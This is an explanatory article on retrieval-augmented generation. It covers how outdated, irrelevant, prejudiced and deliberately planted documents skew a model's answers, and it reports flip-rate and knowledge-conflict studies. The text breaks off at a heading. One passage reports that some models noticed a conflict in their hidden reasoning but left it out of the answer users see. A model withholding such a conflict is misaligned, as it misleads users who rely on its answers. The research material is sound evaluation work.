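# Retrieval-augmented generation: how outdated, irrelevant and biased documents skew answers

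## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where an answer can go wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. A RAG system first searches a collection of documents, or corpus, for text related to the question. It then gives the model the question and the best matches, and the model writes an answer from them. The corpus can be the public web, a hospital's treatment guidelines, a law firm's files or one person's email.

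Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that a language model without search often produces false statements worded with complete certainty, cannot answer from private records outside its training data, and has no information from after its training ended. Searching before answering can reduce these weaknesses. The system can draw on newer and private text, and it can show the user which page an answer came from.

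Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, coined the name for a system that answered questions from 21 million short passages of Wikipedia. One of their tests shows the method's attraction, that changing the documents can update the answers without retraining the model, and its main danger, that outdated documents can produce outdated answers. They asked the system who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 edition of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly. With the 2018 edition and no retraining, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the 2016 edition, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly.

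In an invented example, a housing adviser asks a RAG assistant how much notice a landlord must give a tenant. The corpus contains the current 60-day rule, but also the 30-day rule it replaced, because nobody deleted the old page. The search returns both, along with a page on notice periods for employees and a forum post that repeats a stereotype about single parents as tenants.

### From the corpus to a ranked list

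Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into passages called chunks. Jurafsky and Martin give 100 tokens as a typical length (a token is a word or a piece of one). Commercial defaults can be much longer. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, the default chunk is 800 tokens, and each chunk shares 400 of them with its neighbour. The overlap is meant to keep a sentence from losing its context at a cut, but its benefit is doubtful. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani and Moslonka (2026) found no measurable gain from overlap, while an overlap of 20% made the index 25% larger. They tested one small model, Ministral 8B, and no overlap above 20%, so their result may not apply to OpenAI's 50%. Chunks of 150 to 300 tokens that kept sentences whole worked well in their tests.

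Where a document is cut into passages can determine the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could not properly explain why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the explanation had "the country" instead of the name, and the search ranked it too low to use. In the landlord example, a cut could separate the 30-day figure from a heading that marks the whole page as replaced.

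The system then builds an index, so that it need not scan the entire corpus for every question. For keyword search this is an inverted index, a list of words with the passages that contain each one. The retriever, the component that ranks passages against the question, uses the index to score them. A standard scoring formula is BM25:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\left(\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t}\right)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}}{k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{|d_{\text{avg}}|}\right)+\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}}$$

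Here $q$ is the question, $d$ a passage and $t$ a word in the question. $N$ is the number of passages in the corpus, $\mathrm{df}_t$ the number that contain $t$, and $\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}$ the number of times $t$ occurs in $d$. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction rises with each repetition of a word, but by less each time, and $k$ sets how quickly the rise levels off. $|d|$ is the length of the passage, and $b$ controls how much the score drops for passages longer than average. Common settings are $k$ between 1.2 and 2 and $b = 0.75$.

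Suppose the housing corpus has 1,000 passages, of which 100 contain "notice" and 50 contain "landlord". The scores below are for four passages of average length with invented word counts. They use base-10 logarithms and $k = 1.2$, and they cover only these two words of the question.

| Passage | "notice" | "landlord" | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule (60 days) | 2 | 2 | 1.44 |
| Old rule (30 days) | 2 | 2 | 1.44 |
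| Forum post on single parents | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Notice periods for employees | 5 | 0 | 0.81 |

The two rules get the same score because their wording differs by only one number. The score doesn't depend on whether a rule is still in force.

Keyword search fails when the question and the document use different words for the same thing, as when a tenant asks how long she has before she must move out. Embedding search is the usual remedy. An embedder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The system embeds every passage in advance, embeds the question when it arrives, and compares the two lists by cosine similarity:

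$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adds up the products. The bottom treats the two lists as arrows in space and multiplies their lengths. Dividing by this product means that only the arrows' directions affect the result, and a value of 1 means that they point the same way. OpenAI compares this measure with keyword overlap using the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on keyword overlap but 65% on cosine similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keyword overlap and 28% on cosine similarity.

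Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. Neither search helps much in telling the two landlord rules apart, because pages that differ only in one number will also have nearly the same embedding.

The retriever passes on only the passages with the highest scores, the "top k". OpenAI's service returns 10 by default and 50 at most. A smaller k saves money and time, though OpenAI cautions that it may lower the quality of answers. A larger k can lower quality too. In Bennani and Moslonka's tests, answer quality held steady up to about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text and was 4–5% lower at 10,000.

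Some systems add a reranker, a second model that scores the question and one passage together. This is more accurate than comparing embeddings made separately, but far too slow for a whole corpus, so systems run the reranker only on the retriever's best candidates. *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, records consistent gains in correctness from reranking. A reranker can also discard a passage needed for the answer. Leung and colleagues describe a question about which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The retriever had found both sentences, eight years and four, but the reranker put the eight-year one below the cutoff. The system then named the defendant who received four years.

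### From the list to the answer

The system now assembles a prompt, the text the model reads. In its simplest form, the prompt contains the top passages one after another, then an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", then the question. The model writes its answer as a continuation of the prompt. In newer, agent-based designs, the system also decides when to search and which collection to use, but the model still receives the retrieved text in its prompt.

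In the housing adviser's case, the prompt contains both 60 days and 30 days. Some prompts include instructions for handling such conflicts. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) told models to "choose the most reliable information" when passages conflicted. That instruction does little to help the housing assistant if the chunks have no dates.

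Leung and colleagues tried to measure how much each stage contributes to wrong answers. They ran a RAG system on 3,108 English questions about subjects such as finance, law and medicine, and it got 832 wrong. An automatic classifier then assigned each error to a stage:

- writing the answer, 32.7%
- retrieval, 31.5%
- splitting the documents, 28.7%
- reranking, 7.1%

These shares are rough, because the classifier and human annotators agreed on the stage where an error arose in only 57.8% of the cases both examined, and the humans blamed retrieval more often. But a later fix supports the general finding that about two-thirds of the errors arose before the model wrote anything. When the researchers split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534.

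### The closed-book answer as a baseline

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the documents may not be the cause, because the model might have got the question wrong without them. To check, researchers ask the same model the same question with no documents. They call the result the closed-book answer, after exams in which students may not open their books.

Retrieval can improve or worsen a model's answers. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a study of when search helps, gives an example in which the minimum age for buying a BB gun was 5 in the closed-book answer, produced without retrieved text, and 18 in the answer with it. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) report both effects in a single small model of 8 billion parameters. It answered 42.3% of multiple-choice exam questions correctly closed-book, 98.6% with accurate documents and 27% with documents whose facts the researchers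 had falsified. The accurate documents came from the exam questions themselves, answers included, so no ordinary corpus would produce a score as high as 98.6%. The 27% has to be compared with the closed-book 42.3% to show the effect of the false documents, because on its own it could be the score of a weak model.

Averages can still hide changes in individual answers, so some researchers count only the questions that the model gets right without documents. Yigit-Sert took 100 questions about common misconceptions, of which GPT-4o answered 74 correctly with no documents. When given three Wikipedia passages that a search had picked to match the correct answer, GPT-4o got 37.8% of those 74 wrong. With three false passages, it got 56.8% wrong. The loss with good passages is surprisingly large, and Yigit-Sert suspects that the automatic search left gaps and noise in them. Part of the loss may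 also be chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run and this method counts only changes from right to wrong. *RAG-Stress* (2026), a separate project from *RAGStress*, applies the same filter.

Retrieval can also lower accuracy when no document is false. *MuninAI* (2026) tested three models with the top five search results in the prompt. Compared with answering without documents, accuracy fell by 21.1 percentage points for Qwen3.6, 17.6 for Qwen3.8 and 30.6 for gpt-oss-20b. When the search missed the right document, the two Qwen models tended to decline questions they would have attempted without documents.

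To measure the effect of retrieved documents, the same model has to be tested with and without them. On real questions from Google users, Lewis and colleagues' system scored 44.5%, against 36.6% for the best closed-book competitor. That competitor was a different and much larger model, so the gap of about eight points does not measure what the documents alone contributed.

In the landlord example, if the model answers 60 days closed-book and 30 days after the search, the old page caused the error. If it answers 30 days both times, the model had already learned the old rule in training, and the search failed to correct it.

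### Four faults in the documents

Leung and colleagues did not count faults in the corpus. But even when every stage of the pipeline works as intended, the adviser can still wrongly tell a tenant "30 days" because of what the corpus contains.

The old rule is *outdated*, meaning it was correct when written but no longer is. It ranks as high as the current rule because it addresses the exact question the adviser asked, and models often follow such text when it is in the prompt.

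The page on employees is *irrelevant* to the question. It may be accurate and up to date, but it concerns employers, and the system retrieved it because it repeats the word "notice". Deleting it from the corpus would be a mistake, since the next question might be about a dismissal.

The forum post is *prejudiced* because it attributes a fault to single parents as a group, regardless of how any particular tenant behaves. It is also irrelevant here because it contains no notice period. But if the adviser asked how landlords choose between applicants, the same post would be relevant and recent, so a search that filtered out old and off-topic pages would keep it.

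All of these faults can arise without anyone intending harm. Yang and colleagues point to ordinary causes such as data-entry mistakes, conflicting versions of a document, scanning errors and old content that nobody has removed. A fourth fault is the *planted* document, a harmful document that someone adds to the corpus on purpose. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes such attacks under safety, separately from reliability and fairness.

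### Two meanings of "bias"

People use "bias" to mean two things in these systems. One is a systematic skew, in which answers tend to be wrong in the same direction instead of scattering around the truth. If the housing assistant tends to pick the old rule, its errors always shorten the notice period, whoever the tenant is.

The other is unequal treatment of social groups, called demographic bias, for which researchers have several formal measures. Suppose the assistant gives everyone the correct 60 days but adds a warning about unpaid rent, drawn from the forum post, when the tenant is a single parent. The notice periods are not skewed, but the assistant still treats single parents worse than other tenants.

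Errors can lean in one direction and fall mainly on one group even when no document is prejudiced. If the 30-day rule survived only in old leaflets for single-parent housing schemes, the system would retrieve it more often for single parents' questions than for other tenants'. The resulting errors would all understate the notice period, and they would mainly affect single parents.

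## Outdated documents and why models follow them

The 30-day page in the housing adviser's corpus gave the right notice period until the law changed. A careful reader can often catch a document that was false from the start by comparing it with other sources from its own time. An outdated document passes that check, so the reader has to find out what happened after it was published. The old page is still the right source for some questions, such as how much notice a landlord owed a tenant who left before the change.

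### Why a search returns the old version

In the invented housing corpus, two versions of a rule tied on keyword score because they differed by only one number. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, found nearly the same tie in a corpus of 219,463 Wikipedia articles. To build their test, they used a text-comparison program to list the sentences that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, starting with June and July 2024. Because an edit can reword a sentence without changing a fact, they trained a small language model on 2,000 hand-checked sentence pairs to pick out the factual changes, which it did with 96.8% accuracy. Language models then wrote a question for each change, along with the current answer, the outdated answer and the sentence that supported each. By the November 2024 copy, the test had 96,124 questions.

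The corpus contains both old and new versions of the articles. A plain BM25 search put a current version in the top five for 87.1% of the questions and an outdated version for 88.4%. Ranking newer pages higher cut the outdated figure to 49.5%, but it also cut the current one to 70.2%. With that date weighting apparently still in place, the stronger of two embedders found more current passages than the weaker one (73.1% against 70.2%), but also more outdated ones (55.1% against 52.9%). Adding a reranker raised both figures again. BM25, the embedders and the reranker all rank passages by how closely they match the question's subject, and the old version of a page matches it as closely as the new one.

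Old versions also accumulate, because publishing a new version rarely removes the old one. Ouyang and colleagues point out that search engines cache pages and other sites pass them on, so an old fact can survive long after its source has corrected it. Some archives have to keep old versions because they remain the correct answer for the earlier period. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) covers 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025, in which each amendment is a separate official text that names the rule it replaces and the date it takes effect. If a ministry amends a duty rate four times, the archive contains five versions, and four of them are outdated for a question about today. Medicine has similar archives. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026)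 includes 3,411 series of guidelines from PubMed Central, a free collection of biomedical papers, with each series covering one topic and coming from one organisation.

Having several versions of a document makes questions much harder, even for a capable model. In the customs tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from about ten retrieved clauses and answered 94.1% of questions correctly when a single document held the answer. Its accuracy was 62.0% when several documents had governed the topic in turn and the answer depended on the date.

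### Answers with old and current text side by side

Ouyang and colleagues then measured how an outdated passage affects the answer, using 10,000 of their questions. A grading model gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 when the tested model gave no definite answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The cleanest comparison uses two kinds of prompt, each with seven passages. The first contains the current passage and six that resemble the question but lack the answer. The second replaces one of those six with an outdated passage.

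| Model | Without the outdated passage | With the outdated passage | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 63.9 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 49.2 | 31.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 | 33.4 | 36.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues summarise the loss as at least 20%. Every prompt contained the current passage, so the search did not cause the loss. The prompt also gave the current date and the date each document was last changed, and included an instruction to prioritise the newest information.

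The order of the passages changed the scores a great deal, and in different directions for different models. Llama 70B scored 75.1 with the newest passage first and 51.2 with the oldest first. Qwen 7B scored −2.8 with the newest first, meaning it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, and 44.0 with the oldest first. A developer who switches models but keeps the same order could make the problem worse without noticing.

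When the search found only the outdated version, the models tended to give the old answer with confidence. When it found neither version, they more often replied that they did not know. Ouyang and colleagues therefore conclude that outdated text alone is worse than no relevant text. This conclusion depends on their scoring, which penalizes a wrong answer more than "I don't know", whereas plain accuracy would count both as failures. The heavier penalty seems right for the housing adviser, because a tenant who hears "I don't know" will look the rule up, while one who hears "30 days" may move out a month early.

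The researchers also tested whether each model could tell which passage was current and which was outdated. Llama 70B answered wrongly 4.2% of the time when it got both right and 72.7% of the time when it got neither right. When it recognised the outdated passage as outdated but not the current one as current, 35.9% of its answers were still wrong, so identifying a passage as outdated evidently does not always stop a model from using it.

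These numbers have two weaknesses. The outdated passages are earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they are near-copies of the current text, whereas old pages on the open web vary much more. Also, all three models date from 2024, and two of them are small.

### Right answers that one outdated document overturned

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) isolated the harm an outdated document does by counting only answers that were right without retrieved documents, as Yigit-Sert did with common misconceptions. They collected 317 reversals, cases where an official source had replaced one recommendation or rule with another: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, and later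 guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. In law, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled *Chevron*, the precedent that for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies.

Each reversal comes with a question, the current answer, the superseded answer and a short document in support of each. The model first answers closed-book, then again with the outdated document in its prompt. An answer has flipped if it was right closed-book and is no longer right with the document:

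$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{questions right closed-book but not right with the outdated document}}{\text{questions right closed-book}}$$

Ahmed and colleagues call this "poisoning", although nobody plants the documents. A language model labelled each answer current, superseded or unclear, and unclear answers counted as flips. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 92.5% of 200 answers.

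The main comparison used medical questions and two small models. With neutral wording, which described the document only as retrieved documentation from a given year, Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 16 of the 53 questions it had got right (30%), and Qwen 2.5 7B on 19 of 51 (37%). The researchers then added an instruction: if the document "conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". The flips rose to 35 of 53 (66%) and 38 of 51 (75%), and none of the answers that had flipped under neutral wording became correct again.

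The higher rates may not show a fault in the model, since a model that follows the old document is then doing what the prompt asked. The neutral rates are a better measure of what models do without such instructions, but developers do write these instructions because they want answers to come from the documents. Qwen's rate also rose, from 37% to 61%, when the prompt described the old document as the "most current" one without any instruction to follow it. Llama's rose from 30% to 34%, which could be chance.

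Six models from the same two families received the current document for each of the 87 medical questions and were told to follow it. They corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong closed-book and changed no right answer to a wrong one. The second result shows that merely having a document in the prompt does not cause the models to make mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues report no figure for current documents with neutral wording, so the 97–100% is comparable to the 66% and 75%, not to the 30% and 37%.

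With the instruction to follow the document and the "most current" label, the flip rates in the four fields ranged from 17% to 91%.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
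| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |

Larger models were not reliably safer, and in medicine they did worse. Without any documents, the much newer GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. With one outdated document in the prompt, it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Ahmed and colleagues report this alongside results from prompts that included the instruction to follow the document, so it probably reflects that instruction as well. GPT-5.5 also changed its answer on 12 of 46 questions in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, but the last two samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

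These rates may not carry over to real guidelines, because the test documents were one-line templates with a year and a recommended action. A real guideline gives reasons, cites trials and runs to many pages, which might make it more persuasive or make its age easier to spot. The Wikipedia passages in Ouyang and colleagues' test were real text, and they also did a lot of damage. This suggests that the templates did not create the effect, though they may have changed its size. With only about 50 questions per model, the rates for neutral wording have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way.

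The flip rate also excludes questions the model got wrong closed-book. Qwen 7B got 51 of the 87 medical questions right without documents, and 19 of those answers flipped with neutral wording, which is 37% of its right answers but 22% of all the questions. A model that does better closed-book has more right answers that can flip. Every question in the set concerns a recommendation that changed, so the rates don't measure how often a real search would return an outdated document.

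### Deference

Researchers studied deference, a model's tendency to follow retrieved text that conflicts with what it would otherwise say, well before they tested outdated documents. Most of these researchers used false documents. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took documents containing the name that answered a question and replaced that name with a different one. The language models of that time mostly kept to what they had learned in training, according to a summary in *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024). In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a model could either follow the text or keep to its own answer, depending on how the text presented its evidence.

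Wu and colleagues measured how often models follow their documents. They wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in each supporting document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. When the model had answered correctly without the document and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the model had been wrong and the document was right, both took the document's answer about 90% of the time. Deference is therefore not a fault in itself, because it also lets models correct their own errors.

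Models were less likely to follow a wrong document when its answer was implausible or when they were more confident in their own answer. The medical reference that the researchers used gives 30 mg as the highest daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the altered document gave that figure, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. For every 10 percentage points of extra probability that a model assigned to the answer it gave without a document, it was 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to switch to the document's answer.

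Both factors probably make models more likely to follow outdated documents. A superseded dose is plausible because doctors once used it. If the recommendation changed recently, the model has probably seen the new answer less often in training than the old one, so it is likely to have low confidence in the new one. This is an inference from Wu and colleagues' results, which do not cover outdated text, but it is consistent with the high flip rates in medicine.

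The same work suggests that tests with a single document exaggerate the problem for some models. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents on similar subjects, GPT-4o followed the wrong document 38% of the time, down from 58%, and Claude Opus 24%, down from 29%. Ahmed and colleagues' flip rates come from prompts with one document.

Newer models still tend to follow a document that contradicts an answer they would otherwise get right. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that every model could reliably answer without documents. For each question, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style document supporting a plausible wrong answer. Most responses adopted the wrong answer, though the GPT and Claude models kept the right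 one more often than the others. In the multiple-choice tests, only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict with the document.

When a response did mention a conflict, the document was usually one of the least believable. In a second test, which used realistic tasks such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek also often noted the conflict in their reasoning, which chat services usually hide, but left it out of the answer. These documents were fabricated, and nobody has run the same test with outdated ones. But an outdated document describes something that used to be true, so it is probably one of the plausible ones, which users are least likely to be warned about.

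One response to deference is to have the model check for conflicts before it answers. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a five-step prompt in which the model states what the document implies, states what it would say itself, compares the two, identifies the premise they disagree on, and then decides. As a worst case, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions about common misconceptions, with the misconception itself as the only document. Accuracy was 15.0% with an ordinary prompt and 62.0% with the five-step prompt. They did not test the 500 questions without documents, so it is unclear how many right answers the documents overturned.

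The larger test also included accurate documents. The five-step check raised accuracy on altered documents from 63.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on accurate ones from 84.9% to 67.2% because the model now rejected good evidence too. A simpler instruction, to override the document when it conflicted with established facts, reached 73.5% on the altered documents. On documents with altered times or dates, the changes most relevant to outdated text, the five steps raised accuracy only from 68.8% to 71.3%, within the margin of error.

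### Answering without documents is no cure

Turning retrieval off stops documents from overturning right answers, but a model's closed-book answers can be outdated too. Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on 33 medical reversals that predate the models' training by years and on the 87 recent ones. Accuracy fell from the older set to the recent one, from 100% to 76% for GPT-4o, from 100% to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 97% to 61% for Qwen 7B. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from harder questions rather than recency.

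Guan and colleagues avoided part of that problem by putting the current and the outdated recommendation in the same question. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of guideline versions. Each question offered both recommendations, two wrong options and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, chose the current one 54.9% of the time and the outdated one 25.3% of the time.

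Guan and colleagues found that models were gradually less accurate on newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff, the date after which a model has seen no new text. They attribute this to older guidelines having had more time to gather citations and discussion, so that they appear more often in the training text. A model can therefore give superseded advice even when the guideline changed well before its cutoff.

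In one run on the same questions, one set of search tools raised GPT-5's score from 79.7% to 85.3%, and another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues traced, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search had also added pages that contradicted it.

The customs tests are stronger evidence for retrieval. Sobhani and colleagues tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Average accuracy across eight kinds of question was 26–35% closed-book, 45–58% with retrieved clauses and 50–68% when the researchers supplied the correct documents directly. Every model improved at each step. The closed-book scores may be low simply because these documents were never in the training data, which the model makers do not disclose, but retrieval helps a user with a customs question either way.

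Even with retrieval, models got most answers wrong when the prompt itself contained the wrong version of a rule. In 116 of the customs questions, a short preamble stated a version that did not apply, as happens when someone pastes an old rule into a question. The system placed the correct clauses above the preamble, but no model got more than 25.1% of these questions right, compared with at most 7.9% without retrieval.

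How much outdated text a system can tolerate depends on how good its closed-book answers are. In Ahmed and colleagues' medical figures, Qwen 7B got 51 of 87 questions right closed-book, 86 with current documents and about 12 with outdated ones, if the outdated documents corrected nothing. By a rough calculation, retrieval beats its closed-book answers as long as fewer than 47% of prompts contain an outdated document. GPT-5.5 got 83 right closed-book, apparently also out of 87, and only 9 of those stayed right with outdated documents. Even if it scored perfectly with current documents, retrieval would make it less accurate once about 5% of prompts contained an outdated one. Both thresholds apply only to questions whose answers have changed, and to prompts that tell the model to follow the document. They do suggest that outdated documents in a corpus do more harm as models improve.

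### Whether a date is enough

The prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' test included dates, and the models still followed old text. Ahmed and colleagues examined this more closely using 50 reversals for which an official source shows exactly when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave a model the same old document and question twice, with two answers to choose from, changing only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The document was still valid on the first date but not on the second, so a model that used the date properly would switch from the old answer to the new one.

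The measure is the share of old answers while the document was valid minus the share after it expired. A score of 1 means the model switched every time, and 0 means the date made no difference overall. The researchers also tried prompts that stated when the document stopped applying, in a sentence or a small table.

| Model | Date only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
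| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen 72B switched correctly on 6 of the 50 reversals when given the date alone, and on all 50 when the end date was stated. The low scores in the first column are partly reasonable, because many old rules are still in force and a 2019 document is not necessarily outdated in 2026. To see that a rule has changed, the model has to remember the change or read about it. In the experiments above, the models often gave the current answer closed-book, so they remembered some of the changes, but a date alone rarely led them to use that knowledge.

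A document seldom includes the date when its content stops being accurate. The writer of the 30-day page could not have known when the law would change. That date has to come from another source, such as a record of which rule replaced which.

Ahmed and colleagues also examined how the date affects the answer inside the two large models. A model represents each piece of text in a prompt as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. The researchers took two prompts that differed only in the date, so that the document was still valid in one and had expired in the other. They copied the numbers at the date's position from the first prompt into the second. This shifted the model's preference back to the old recommendation by 23.08 logits in Qwen 72B and 7.82 in Llama 70B, almost exactly as much as changing the date itself did. (Logits are the raw scores that a model turns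 into probabilities.) Copying the numbers at the position of the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

Some of the components that carried this information also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare rather than a special mechanism for expired documents. The experiment covered only 20 reversals per model, all chosen because the model switched its answer correctly. It therefore shows how a date affects the answer when the model uses it, but not why the model often fails to use it.

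A system can also act earlier and try to keep old documents out of the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues built an index with one current and two outdated documents for each reversal, and reranked the search results with a fixed formula:

$$\text{score}=\frac{S+R}{2}+\frac{W}{10}$$

Here $S$ is the cosine similarity between the document and the question. The recency $R$ runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and $W$ is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one rule replacing another and 0 otherwise. When the dates were correct, flip rates for Qwen 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four drops were statistically significant. The rates remained high. The lowest of the four was 52.9%, for GPT-4o in medicine, down from 62.1%.

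The formula depends entirely on its dates. When the researchers removed them, three of the flip rates fell by 1 to 4 points and one rose by 1.1, all changes small enough to be due to chance. When they supplied wrong dates, the reranker never chose the current document. Part of the weakness may be how the formula measures recency. $R$ is spread over the whole index, so in an index that covers 30 years, two versions of a rule written three years apart differ by only 0.05 in the final score. A slightly closer match in wording is enough to rank the old version first. The formula also lowers the score of every old document, including rules that nobody has replaced.

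## Telling whether a document still applies

An old rule can still be in force and a page from last week can be wrong, so a system choosing between documents needs to know each one's *validity period*, the time during which its content holds.

Until the end of 2024, a tenant in Germany who objected to a landlord's notice on grounds of hardship had to send a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this change in a test of legal questions. A page that gives the old rule applies to objections made up to 31 December 2024 but not to later ones, regardless of when the page was written.

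Most systems store a document's publication date or last-modified date, neither of which shows when the document stopped applying. A law can be published months before it takes effect, and the last-modified date changes whenever someone corrects a typo or moves the page to a new site. Recency, meaning how new a document is compared with today or with the rest of the corpus, is calculated from one of these dates, so it has the same limitation. This helps explain why dates alone changed so few answers in Ahmed and colleagues' tests.

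### Where "prefer the newest" fails

The simplest rule for a system whose documents are dated is to prefer the newest one. It fails when an older law governs the events in question. In one of Prior and colleagues' cases, set on 3 March 2017, German police stop a driver who smells strongly of alcohol, and an officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order is unlawful because police gained the power to do this in drink-driving cases only on 24 August 2017. A system that relied on the newest law would wrongly treat the order as lawful.

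The same problem arises in Chinese criminal law. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2010 case in which the 2009 and 2023 versions of an article of the law on probation lead to opposite conclusions. When asked to recite articles as they stood in different years, all the models tested did best on versions from 2021–2022, close to the end of their training data, and worse on earlier and later ones.

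The rule also fails when a new page repeats outdated text. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a large sample of English web pages for errors that the publisher of the Internet's technical standards had officially corrected. For 60 of 2,321 corrections, the sample contained the uncorrected wording on pages collected more than a month after someone reported the error. In one case, the uncorrected wording gives a message code as 51 instead of 53. Some of these copies may be older than the correction, but a system that dates pages by when it collected them would treat them all as newer.

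A more recent date can also raise a page's rank when a language model does the reranking. Fang and colleagues, cited by Prior and colleagues, added invented publication dates to passages without changing their content, and the models moved the passages with later dates up the list.

Retracted papers are an even harder case, because a journal that withdraws a paper's findings usually publishes nothing in their place. A search that ranks the newest version first then has no newer version to find.

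Models rarely recall from training that an article has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had drawn a lot of attention on social media. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B said that 29 (18%) had been retracted, compared with 25 (16%) for Gemma 3 27B and 19 (12%) for DeepSeek R1 70B.

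The models often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they seem to have judged the text in the prompt without using what they had learned in training. When they did report a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. They wrongly reported one in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers about unretracted articles.

If a RAG system retrieves a retracted paper, the model is unlikely to flag the problem unless the retraction notice comes with it. Work by Gracia, who co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses, suggests that the notice is often missing. He estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly a third of those he searched for. An AI model checked a sample of 145 and found no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection for 115 (79%). Copies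 from the same sources could easily enter the corpus a RAG system searches.

Retraction doesn't always mean the findings are false. About 27% of the retraction notices for these papers cite errors or unreliable results, while 10% cite duplicate publication. Showing a warning beside a retracted paper may therefore serve readers better than deleting it.

### Weighting documents by age

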